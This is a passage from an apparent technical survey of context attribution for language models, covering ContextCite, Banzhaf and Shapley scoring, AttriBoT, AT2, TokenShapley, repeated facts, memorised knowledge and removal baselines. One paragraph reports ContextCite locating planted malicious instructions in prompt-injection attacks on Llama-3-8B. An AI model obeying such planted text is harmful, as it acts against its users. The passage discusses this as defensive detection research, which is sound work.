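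The coin tosses also help, because they give each sentence its own random pattern of presence and absence across the 32 runs. If a sentence matters, the log-odds rise and fall with its pattern, while an irrelevant sentence matches them only by chance. Sparse regression theory implies that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number. If k stayed the same, a text with 980 sentences would therefore need about 1.5 times as many runs as one with 98, whereas leave-one-out would need ten times as many.

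Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the method's scores predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when the sources were single words instead of sentences. The number of words an answer depends on is larger than the number of sentences, and words interact more strongly than sentences do.

### Banzhaf values with a penalty

Ignore the penalty for a moment and suppose that the analyst runs the model on all 2ᵈ subsets. Each sentence is present in half of them. For any two sentences, a quarter of the subsets contain both, a quarter contain neither and a quarter contain each one alone. The presence of one sentence therefore reveals nothing about the presence of another, and the regression can estimate each weight separately. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, the least-squares weight is a difference between two averages:

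w(i) = average of g over subsets with i − average of g over subsets without i

Matching each subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i gives:

w(i) = (1 / 2ᵈ⁻¹) × Σ [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

This is the Banzhaf value of sentence i, with the log-odds as the value function. Covert and colleagues showed that this holds for any equally weighted fit, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the result to estimate Banzhaf values from a sample of subsets.

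To obtain Shapley values instead, the regression would have to weight each subset as Kernel SHAP does, by (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where s is the number of sentences kept out of d and C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. These weights are largest for nearly full and nearly empty contexts, which coin tosses almost never produce. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the subsets keep between 39 and 59.

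*ProxySPEX* (2025) gives formulas that split a value function into effects of single sources and interactions among pairs, triples and larger groups. The Banzhaf value uses only the single-source term, while the Shapley value adds a share of every interaction among an odd number of sources. The two values are therefore equal if no interaction involves more than two sources. They can differ when three sentences state the same fact, as with the three interchangeable phrases in the spam filter.

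The published scores are best read as sparse estimates of Banzhaf values. Even with data on every subset, the LASSO penalty would move each weight from its Banzhaf value towards zero by the same amount and set the smallest weights to exactly zero, so a sentence with a small effect can score zero. With only 32 runs, two sentences may also be included in mostly the same runs by chance, and LASSO may then credit one with the other's effect. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs.

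### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores with two measures that later papers have adopted. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring sources, T, and measures how much less likely the original answer y\* becomes:

drop(k) = log P(y\* | x_N) − log P(y\* | x_{N∖T})

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources. The analyst draws new random subsets, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences it keeps, and compares the predictions with the actual probabilities:

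LDS = rank correlation between Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} score(i) and P(y\* | x_{Sⱼ})

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put all the subsets in the right order.

Each test favors one of the methods. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the drop for k = 1, because leave-one-out measures the drop from deleting each source on its own. The LDS favors ContextCite because it checks linear predictions on random subsets, which ContextCite learns to make.

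The 2024 experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The model answers questions about a Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, answers questions that require several documents in HotpotQA, and summarises news articles in CNN DailyMail. On Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and text similarity on both tests. It also beat the baselines in a smaller trial with Llama-3-70B.

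The attention baseline averaged the weights that a model's attention heads give to earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues later learned how much to rely on each head. Their method performed about as well as methods that delete text for every new example, so averaging had evidently obscured information that the heads carried.

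Trinh and colleagues repeated both tests on newer models in 2026. Their comparison includes AttriBoT, a cheaper approximation of leave-one-out.

| Model and dataset | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TyDi QA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 64.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CNN DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.85 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
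| Qwen3-8B, TyDi QA | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.85 | 45.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, CNN DailyMail | 0.94 | 0.87 | 51.9 | 104.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, TyDi QA | 0.90 | 0.88 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, CNN DailyMail | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55.9 | 64.0 |

ContextCite has the higher LDS in every row, but on Qwen3-8B, removing its top-ranked source causes only about half the drop that removing AttriBoT's does. Comparisons with Shapley values are also mixed. In 2024, ContextCite's equal weighting found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's weighting, especially with few runs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B. In one comparison, deleting SHAP's top three sources lowered the answer's average log-likelihood by 0.88, compared with 0.80 for ContextCite's. The LDS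 result therefore looks solid, but the best way to find the few most important sentences depends on the model.

### Checking answers and shortening contexts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using the scores to improve a model's work. To check an answer, they gave Llama-3-8B only the k highest-scoring sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence and computed its AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. To shorten the context, they had the model answer the question again from the same k sentences and measured F1, the word overlap with the reference answer. For HotpotQA, they supplied the whole short document around each chosen sentence. The table gives the change relative to using the full context, on 1,000 questions per dataset.

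| Sentences selected | HotpotQA, AUC | HotpotQA, F1 | Natural Questions, AUC | Natural Questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | −1.3% | | |
| 2 | +3.3% | +2.7% | | |
| 4 | +1.4% | +3.1% | +2.5% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +1.3% | +4.8% | +0.6% |
| 16 | +1.2% | 0.0% | +3.3% | +1.2% |
| 32 | | | +1.4% | +1.3% |
| 64 | | | +1.2% | +0.6% |
| 128 | | | −0.4% | −0.1% |

The gains are modest, at one to five percent, and depend on k. The selected sentences are the ones behind the original answer, which may have been wrong. The paper's explanation for why shortening can still help is that the model sometimes uses the right sentences but misinterprets them because the rest of the text interferes. If it relied on the wrong sentences, shortening can't help. These runs used 256 deletions per answer, which is a lot of computation for gains of this size.

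### Causes and supporting evidence

A sentence can cause a model to make a statement without supporting that statement. If the model misreads a sentence, nothing in the text may support its answer, but the misread sentence still gets a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. ContextCite looks only for causes, which makes it useful for finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first in 90. In another case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained planted text. The top-scoring sentence was about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the model still refused when the planted text was removed.

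A sentence can also support a statement and still score close to zero. Asked which party the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B answered the Liberal Party of Australia, but no sentence in the article about him scored above 0.04. Either the model could answer without the article or the answer appears in the article several times, and the scores don't show which.

Yuan and colleagues studied the effect of repetition by running ContextCite with Qwen3-4B on six-page inputs from long documents. The passage marked as the correct evidence had an average rank of 2.7 when no other passage stated the fact and 13.0 when the fact also appeared elsewhere. When the fact was repeated, the marked passage received about a third of the usual score, and the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally would. This roughly fits the Banzhaf value, which gives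 each of two interchangeable copies half the effect and each of three a quarter. Leave-one-out would do worse, since the model still gave 76% of its correct answers when the researchers masked only the marked passage, compared with 20% when they masked every copy, though these figures come from only 25 questions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues had suggested that low scores throughout the context would reveal an answer that came from the model's training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a number in the supplied passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 35 of 426 claims. ContextCite's scores separated these claims from the rest with an AUC of 0.507 and leave-one-out scores with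 an AUC of 0.541, where 0.5 is chance.

With only 35 such claims, the confidence interval for ContextCite runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so any signal would be too weak to use. Abbas and colleagues think this is because deletion removes evidence for a value without offering a rival one. The model can still get the value from another passage or from memory, so the score stays low either way. Trinh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training models on some of the passages beforehand. ContextCite's scores fell after training, but the researchers still couldn't use them to identify which passages the models had learned.

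### When the wording changes but the meaning survives

Rescoring tracks the probability of one exact string. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a correct answer can look unlikely because the model prefers another way of putting it. Deleting a sentence can shift this competition. Let G be the set of all answers that mean the same as y\*. Then:

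log P(y\* | x_S) = log P(G | x_S) + log P(y\* | G, x_S)

The first term on the right is the probability of the meaning, and the second is the probability of the wording given that meaning.

Suppose a biography contains two sentences, "Her father was a physician" and "She grew up as a doctor's daughter". A user asks what her father did, and the model answers "physician". Here are some invented probabilities:

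| Sentences present | "physician" | "doctor" | Either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Second only | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The leave-one-out score of the first sentence is ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64. The change in meaning accounts for ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 of this, and the change in wording for the other 2.59. Shapley and Banzhaf values of the log-probability also split into a meaning part and a wording part because both are additive. ContextCite's log-odds split almost the same way when the answer is long and so has a low probability.

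The score of 2.64 correctly reflects the first sentence's role in leading the model to generate the word "physician", but it is misleading as an explanation of why the answer included the claim that the father practised medicine. The problem grows with the length of the answer. If deleting a sentence makes each token of a 60-token answer 10% less likely, the whole answer becomes about 560 times less likely and the sentence scores 6.3, even if the model would still have generated the same claims in slightly different words. The score of 58.1 in the Antarctica example may also combine a loss of facts with a loss of phrasing.

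P(G | x_S) is at least as large as P(y\* | x_S), so a rescored probability can show that a meaning survived a deletion but not that it was lost. If "physician" still has a probability of 0.8 after a deletion, the meaning has a probability of at least 0.8. If the word's probability falls to 0.05, the meaning's probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. The bound is useless for a paragraph, because even the original wording is very improbable.

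Corrections designed for multiple-choice questions don't carry over easily. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as P(G | x) − P(y\* | x), which rises from 0.25 to 0.85 in the example. Calculating it requires a list of every synonym, and listing every paraphrase of a paragraph is impossible. Holtzman and colleagues instead adjust each answer's score for how likely the answer is in that type of task, regardless of the question. That adjustment is the same before and after a deletion, so it cancels out of an attribution score.

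Choosing a shorter target helps. Abbas and colleagues compared the log-probability of each claim with and without the supplied passages, first over the whole sentence and then only at the disputed number. With Qwen2.5-7B, the shorter target raised the AUC for detecting claims made from memory from 0.596 to 0.721, and the AUC also rose on the other five models. Only one of a sentence's dozen or so tokens carries the number, so most of the change in the sentence's probability is unrelated to that fact. Their test removes all the passages at once, but ContextCite can target a single date or name in the same way. A one-word target still shares probability with its synonyms, as "physician" does with "doctor". An analyst who cares only about the claim, and not its wording, has to regenerate the answer, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* does in its second test.

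## Making leave-one-out affordable: AttriBoT

ContextCite saves runs by estimating average effects over random deletions instead of deleting each sentence on its own. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out and make it cheaper to compute. Their score for source i rescores the model's original answer y\*:

LOO(i) = log P(y\* | x_N) − log P(y\* | x_{N∖{i}})

Leave-one-out attribution over n sources takes n + 1 forward passes, or runs of the network over a text. The model already does the computation for one of these, the pass with all sources present, when it generates the answer.

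A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. If each source has T tokens, the n deletions together require about 2PT × n(n − 1) operations. Doubling the document's length therefore requires about four times as much computation, because it doubles both the number of passes and the text processed in each pass.

### Where the savings come from

Much of this work is repeated. In each layer, a transformer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, which are lists of numbers that later tokens use. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. Deleting the fortieth sentence therefore leaves the keys and values of the first 39 unchanged, so the program can store and reuse them. On average, half the text comes before the deletion, which halves the computation in theory. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6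 times, and the scores changed only by rounding errors.

The program can also score whole paragraphs first by deleting each in turn. It then joins the few highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter context and deletes their sentences one at a time. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B the correlation between the two was 0.97. With H sentences in each paragraph and a fixed number of paragraphs kept, the speed-up approaches H for long documents.

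After the large model writes an answer, a smaller model from the same family can compute how probable that answer is with and without each source. The smaller model doesn't need to be able to write the answer itself. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

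The small model can also act as a filter. It scores every source, and the large model then scores only the few that scored highest. The 8B model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model.

### The cost of a 1,000-sentence document

The table's example is a document of 100 paragraphs, with ten sentences per paragraph and 25 tokens per sentence. One pass of a 70B model over its 25,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. The table lists compute in multiples of that pass, calculated with the formulas of Liu and colleagues. The calculations leave out the question and the answer, which are short by comparison.

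| Method | Cost in full passes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 999 | 1 |
| With stored keys and values | 500 | 2 |
| Stored values, 8B model as filter, 70B model on the top ten sentences | 57 | 17 |
| Stored values, paragraphs first, five kept | 51 | 20 |
| The same, with the 8B model throughout | 5.9 | 170 |
| The same, with the 1B model throughout | 0.7 | 1,350 |
| ContextCite with 32 runs | 16 | 62 |

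Nearly all the compute in filtering goes to the small model's scan of the whole document. The large model then reads only ten sentences at a time, which adds less than a tenth of a pass, so there is little reason to skip the large model's reading after a small model has scored everything.

ContextCite's 32 runs use as much compute as 16 full passes because each run keeps about half the text. That is less than any version of leave-one-out that uses the 70B model for the whole document, although ContextCite could use a small model too. The advantage disappears for short texts. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which presents a rival method with one deletion per sentence, points out that a fixed budget of 32 or 256 runs saves compute only when the input has more sentences than runs.

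### How accuracy falls

Liu and colleagues tested these methods with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA contain Wikipedia text, with 50 and 41 sentences per question on average, and QASPER contains research papers with 38 paragraphs. For each question, they used a statistical test to identify the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. They then measured how close to the top each method ranked those sources.

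Combining the speed-ups made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Accuracy fell gradually as the small model shrank and as the program kept fewer paragraphs. Small models from another family, such as Mistral 7B in place of a small Llama, did somewhat worse. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences needed for each answer, a 300-fold speed-up lowered agreement with the human labels by only 10%. Agreement with the large model's own scores fell more.

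AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. However, the test measured accuracy by how well each method recovers leave-one-out scores, which favours AttriBoT because ContextCite estimates Banzhaf values. The results are convincing evidence that AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out, but not that leave-one-out is the better score.

### AT2: learning from past deletions

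AttriBoT still deletes text for every new answer. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), a 2025 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes text in advance and learns to predict the effects.

Its predictions use the weights that the model's attention heads give to earlier tokens. Let A_h(i) be the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of source i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. AT2 computes:

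score(i) = Σ_h θ(h) × A_h(i)

The coefficients θ(h) determine how much to rely on each head and are the same for all documents. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers deleted a random half of the input 32 times and recorded the log-odds of the original answer each time. They then chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with these results. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as running ContextCite with 32 deletions on each of 2,000 answers.

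After that, attributing a new answer requires no deletions. The model already computes the attention weights while generating the answer, although fast implementations don't store them. Even including the time to recompute them, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. On HotpotQA, shortening the context with AT2's scores improved answers more than using scores from 32 deletions.

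Because AT2 learns from random halves, it approximates ContextCite's scores rather than leave-one-out scores. Correlation also ignores scale, so AT2 scores rank sources but don't give the drop in log-odds from deleting one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that the formula sums separate contributions, so it can't represent interactions between sources. They also note that attention helps compute the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token the model writes. If "cat" has probability 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model attends to text relevant to both, even though it writes only one.

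### TokenShapley: a different game

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids deletions by changing the value function. It stores each token in the document with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it embeds the text before that token and finds the most similar stored entry. In the version tested, v(S) is 1 if the nearest entry in S holds the token being explained, and 0 otherwise. Computing exact Shapley values for this game takes time proportional to the length of the document, instead of requiring 2ⁿ evaluations.

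The game describes the lookup table, not the language model. Removing an entry from S doesn't change the other embeddings, and the calculation doesn't use the model's probability for the answer. A document token can therefore receive full credit for matching the answer even if the model produced the answer from memory.

TokenShapley is good at finding text that states the answer. On Natural Questions, its top five sentences matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.417, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 runs. It is much worse at predicting how the model's output changes when text is removed. When Trinh and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B, TokenShapley's linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 across five datasets, while ContextCite's ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. TokenShapley's scores are therefore better suited to finding citations than to explaining the model's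 behaviour.

### Duplicated sources

Computing leave-one-out scores faster doesn't help when the exact scores are misleading. Leave-one-out gives almost no credit to either copy of a repeated fact, as with the spam filter that needs only one of two phrases. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before scoring.

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but many copies are restatements. Yuan and colleagues found that 19.5% of 154 questions about long documents depended on a fact that also appeared outside the marked evidence. An independent check by two reviewers suggests the true share is closer to a third. In about half of these cases, a copy was in a different form, typically a sentence that repeated a value from a chart, so comparing text would miss it.

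The researchers then covered the evidence with grey boxes and asked the questions again. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | No known copy, evidence covered | Copy present, marked evidence covered | Copy present, all known instances covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 93.8 | 53.1 |

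The columns with copies are based on only 26 to 32 answers per model, but the gaps between them are large. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol are harder to interpret because the fact was still somewhere on the page for many of its surviving answers without a known copy.

Removing all the copies together solves this problem. If E is the set of sources that state a fact, the score becomes v(N) − v(N∖E), which measures dependence on the fact rather than on one passage. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that writes out the fact, searches for passages that might state it and has a model check each one. Covering the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between covering the marked evidence and covering every known instance, but the detector still missed nearly half of the pages with copies. Removing the whole set also can't show which copy the model read.

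If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score near zero in AttriBoT's paragraph step, and the program may discard both before it scores any sentences. If the copies are in the same paragraph, deleting the paragraph removes them together, so the paragraph scores high, but each sentence then scores near zero. A high-scoring paragraph full of low-scoring sentences is therefore a reason to look for a repeated fact.

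### Facts the model already knows

Removing a sentence from the context doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a sentence can score low if the model has already learned the fact it states. Suppose a model gives a date with probability 0.95 when a document states it. If the probability falls to 0.02 without the relevant sentence, the sentence scores ln(0.95/0.02) = 3.86. If the model learned the date in training and still gives it with probability 0.90 without the sentence, the sentence scores ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05.

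In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and holding back a second collection, which let them control what the models knew. Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from each collection. When the models answered without the passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42% to 77% for Llama-3-8B and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had learned the material.

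The study measures a ranking's quality on the original model, before fine-tuning, using the gain in accuracy from having all six passages. Quality is the geometric mean of the share of this gain that the top-ranked passages recover alone and the share that disappears when they are deleted. Consistency measures how closely the rankings before and after fine-tuning agree, with most of the weight on the top places.

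| Model | Method | Quality, top passage | Quality, top three | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | AttriBoT | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | AttriBoT | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | TokenShapley | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Two random rankings of six passages would have a consistency of about 0.33, so AttriBoT's rankings on the two 8B models before and after fine-tuning agreed little more than random ones would. Its scores also fell overall, as expected from the example of the date, while TokenShapley's hardly changed because they don't use the answer's probability. New knowledge may not be the only cause of the low consistency, since fine-tuning on any text could reorder six passages on the same subject.

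A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting a passage from a particular model's input, and this effect shrinks when the model has learned the passage's contents and no longer needs it. The score is then correct, but a low value doesn't mean that the passage is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues treat the changes in score as a failure because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents, which is a reasonable objection if the score is meant to measure evidence.

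Their proposed addition labels each passage by source but doesn't correct the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, it labels a passage "context" if the passage gets at least an equal share of the positive credit, here one sixth, and "training" otherwise. The labels were right about half the time, which is chance for this dataset. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. An obvious weakness is that irrelevant passages also get little credit, so the rule labels them "training" whether or not the model has ever seen them.

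Abbas and colleagues found a similar limit with their altered numbers. Across six models, leave-one-out scores distinguished claims made from memory from other claims with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67. Removing all the passages and measuring the change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed number did better, averaging 0.79. But this method mostly detects what the model knows rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it followed the altered passage when given it.

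## What replaces a removed piece of text

ContextCite and AttriBoT delete whole sentences, and the remaining text usually still reads normally. Deleting a single word often leaves a broken sentence, so the analyst can replace the word instead. This choice of removal baseline changes the score, as it did for the census answers.

### One word, five removals

Suppose a user writes "I take my coffee with" and the model continues with "milk". To find out how much "coffee" contributed, the analyst removes it and rescores "milk".

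| Removal | What the model reads | Question the score answers | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "I take my with" | How does the prompt compare with a shorter one? | Grammar; later words move up one position |
| Insert a placeholder | "I take my", a padding token, "with" | How does "coffee" compare with this token? | The token is unfamiliar in mid-sentence |
| Block attention | "I take my", a gap, "with" | What if no later token could draw on "coffee"? | Grammar; the gap in positions is unfamiliar |
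| Substitute a word | "I take my tea with" | Why "coffee" rather than "tea"? | The score depends on the substitute |
| Average over words | Every possible token in turn | How much does "coffee" add to what the other words imply? | Predictable words score near zero; the cost is high |

Deleting a word removes its information, but it can also leave the remaining text ungrammatical, and the measured effect mixes the two. Deleting "coffee" from "I take my coffee with" lowers the probability of "milk" partly because the coffee is gone and partly because "I take my with" has no sensible continuation.

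Changing characters can also alter how the tokenizer splits the text around them. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this in DNA models, where a common test replaces letters with the placeholder N. DNABERT-2 groups frequent letter sequences into single tokens, and replacing 20 to 50 letters multiplied its token count by 1.28 to 1.67. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter, so its count stayed the same. The test therefore measured the effect of lost evidence in HyenaDNA, but mixed it with the effect of new token boundaries in DNABERT-2. Removing whole English words changes token boundaries less than removing parts of words does.

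Blocking attention to a word avoids new token boundaries and keeps the other words in their original positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test attribution scores on Llama-3.1-8B, preventing every other token from attending to the removed one. The block has to cover more than the answer, because "with" could still pick up information about "coffee" and pass it on. When no later token can attend to "coffee" in any layer, the computation is the same as after deletion, except that the position numbers skip one. Blocking therefore doesn't repair the grammar, and it requires access to the model's internals.

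Substitution keeps the sentence natural, but the result depends heavily on the new word. Suppose "milk" has probability 0.5 after "coffee", 0.6 after "tea" and 0.1 after "medicine". "Coffee" then scores ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 with "tea" as the substitute and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 with "medicine". A substitute works well when the question contains a comparison, as when Abbas and colleagues swapped a date for a false one to see which the model would repeat. For longer units, the model can write the replacement itself, as in some studies of reasoning steps.

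### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token in the model's vocabulary, weighting each one by how well it fits the rest of the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on a single substitute.

Write a for the text before the removed token w, b for the text after it and y\* for the original answer. The score compares the answer's probability with and without knowledge of w:

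A(w) = log [ P(y\* | a, w, b) / P(y\* | a, b) ]

Here P(y\* | a, b) still assumes that some token stands between a and b, but leaves open which one. A language model doesn't output this probability directly, because it only predicts text from everything before it. It can be written as an average over candidates w′:

P(y\* | a, b) = Σ P(y\* | a, w′, b) × B(w′)

The weight B(w′) is the probability that w′ fills the gap, given the text on both sides. Bayes' rule expresses it through predictions that run from left to right:

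B(w′) = P(w′ | a) × P(b | a, w′) / Σ P(w″ | a) × P(b | a, w″)

The model can compute every factor on the right-hand side. The analyst puts each candidate in the gap, runs the model on the whole text, and records the probabilities of the candidate, of the words after it, and of the answer.

Here is the calculation for the coffee prompt, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only four words:

| Word in the gap | Probability after "I take my" | Probability that "with" follows | Product | Weight B | Probability of "milk" |
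|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| tea | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| medicine | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| time | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

"Time" is the most likely word after "I take my", but "with" seldom follows it, so its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The average probability of "milk" is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, and "coffee" scores ln(0.5/0.34) = 0.39. If the user had written "medicine" and received "milk", "medicine" would score ln(0.1/0.34) = −1.22, because a typical word in its place would have made "milk" more likely.

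This is leave-one-out with conditional removal. Conditional distributions were hard to obtain for the census data, but a language model has its own. The weights therefore reflect the model's predictions of what people write, which may differ from what they actually write.

Conditional removal also limits how high a score can be. The average includes the original word with weight B(w), so P(y\* | a, b) is at least B(w) × P(y\* | a, w, b), and the score is at most ln(1/B(w)). For "coffee" the limit is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. A word that the rest of the prompt makes 99% certain can't score above about 0.01, even if the model relies on it completely. As with the two features that were always equal, a low score may mean only that other words carry the same information. A word the model ignores gets no credit, because the score is zero when no candidate changes the answer's probability.

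### What the experiments found

Shilpika and colleagues computed scores for seven prompts and eight models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. They adapted the prompts from public benchmarks and included a trick question about the year in which Albert Einstein visited Mars. Each model answered each prompt once with greedy decoding. For random decoding, the researchers sampled 500 answers per prompt and explained the most frequent one.

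The labels "Sentence" and "Question", which structured some of the prompts, received high scores. "Passage" scored lower, and so did "Sentence" in GPT-Neo, where the tokenizer splits the word in two. The limit on the score would explain this if each half of a word is easy to guess from the other half.

One negative score led to a better prompt. Llama-3.2-1B was given a passage about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch year, and it wrote a garbled answer that contained "1997". The second half of the label "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred the ending of "Sentence" there. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently, and it gave the same answer with the nonsense word "Passentence".

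They also filled each position in turn with the most likely candidates that together covered 90% of the probability, and regenerated the answer each time. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores produced more varied answers and fewer exact copies of the original. This supports the scores because it measures actual outputs as well as the probability of a fixed one.

The paper's claim about training is weaker. In the newer models, tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many such tokens were hard to guess, which Shilpika and colleagues take as a sign that the models had not fully learned the distribution of their training text. The two models also differ from the others in age and training data, so seven prompts can't isolate the cause. The researchers plan to test the idea on checkpoints saved during training.

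They then compared their scores with five other methods, including LIME, occlusion and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. On four tests and six models, the new scores were usually better than the others or close to them. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of dropping them, which may have favoured a method that does the same.

For a prompt of 20 tokens, leave-one-out takes 21 runs by deletion and a million by averaging over a vocabulary of 50,000. Many newer models have larger vocabularies and would need more. Shilpika and colleagues used A100 graphics processors on a supercomputer, and the running time rose with vocabulary size. Log-probabilities for the same text can vary slightly between runs, so they also had to force the processors to repeat their arithmetic exactly, which slowed the runs further.

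They suggest keeping only the most probable candidates. The shortlist would have to depend on the later words too, since a word that seems unlikely after "I take my" may become likely once "with" follows. Shapley values would require far more computation because they use coalitions with several words missing. Two missing words already have 2.5 billion possible combinations, so an analyst would have to sample.

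### Does a mask token mean "no information"?

A placeholder needs only one run per coalition, but in 2026 two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether it can represent missing text.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how small formatting changes affect 50 ordinary language models. They replaced words with a mask token and measured the joint effects of groups of words. They describe the mask as a "clean and consistent baseline" that removes a word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in almost the same words.

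Most of these models have no mask token, so Qin and colleagues used the unknown-word token in Llama 2 and Mistral, a reserved token in Llama 3, the end-of-text token in most of the Qwen models, and an image-padding token in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. None of these tokens normally stands for a hidden word. An end-of-text token usually separates unrelated documents in training, so placing one after "I take my" may weaken the influence of those words too.

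The choice of replacement token isn't consistent across models either. The comparison of Qwen3 models of different sizes uses the image padding token for two of them and the end-of-text token for the other four, so part of any difference between the models could come from the token. The paper proves that its group effects add up to the model's output for every masked input, but the proof holds for any replacement token, so it doesn't show that the tokens used here are neutral.

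*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that removing text is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with that kind of removal. Steerling-8B, the paper's diffusion language model, was trained on inputs with random masks, while ordinary models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing text.

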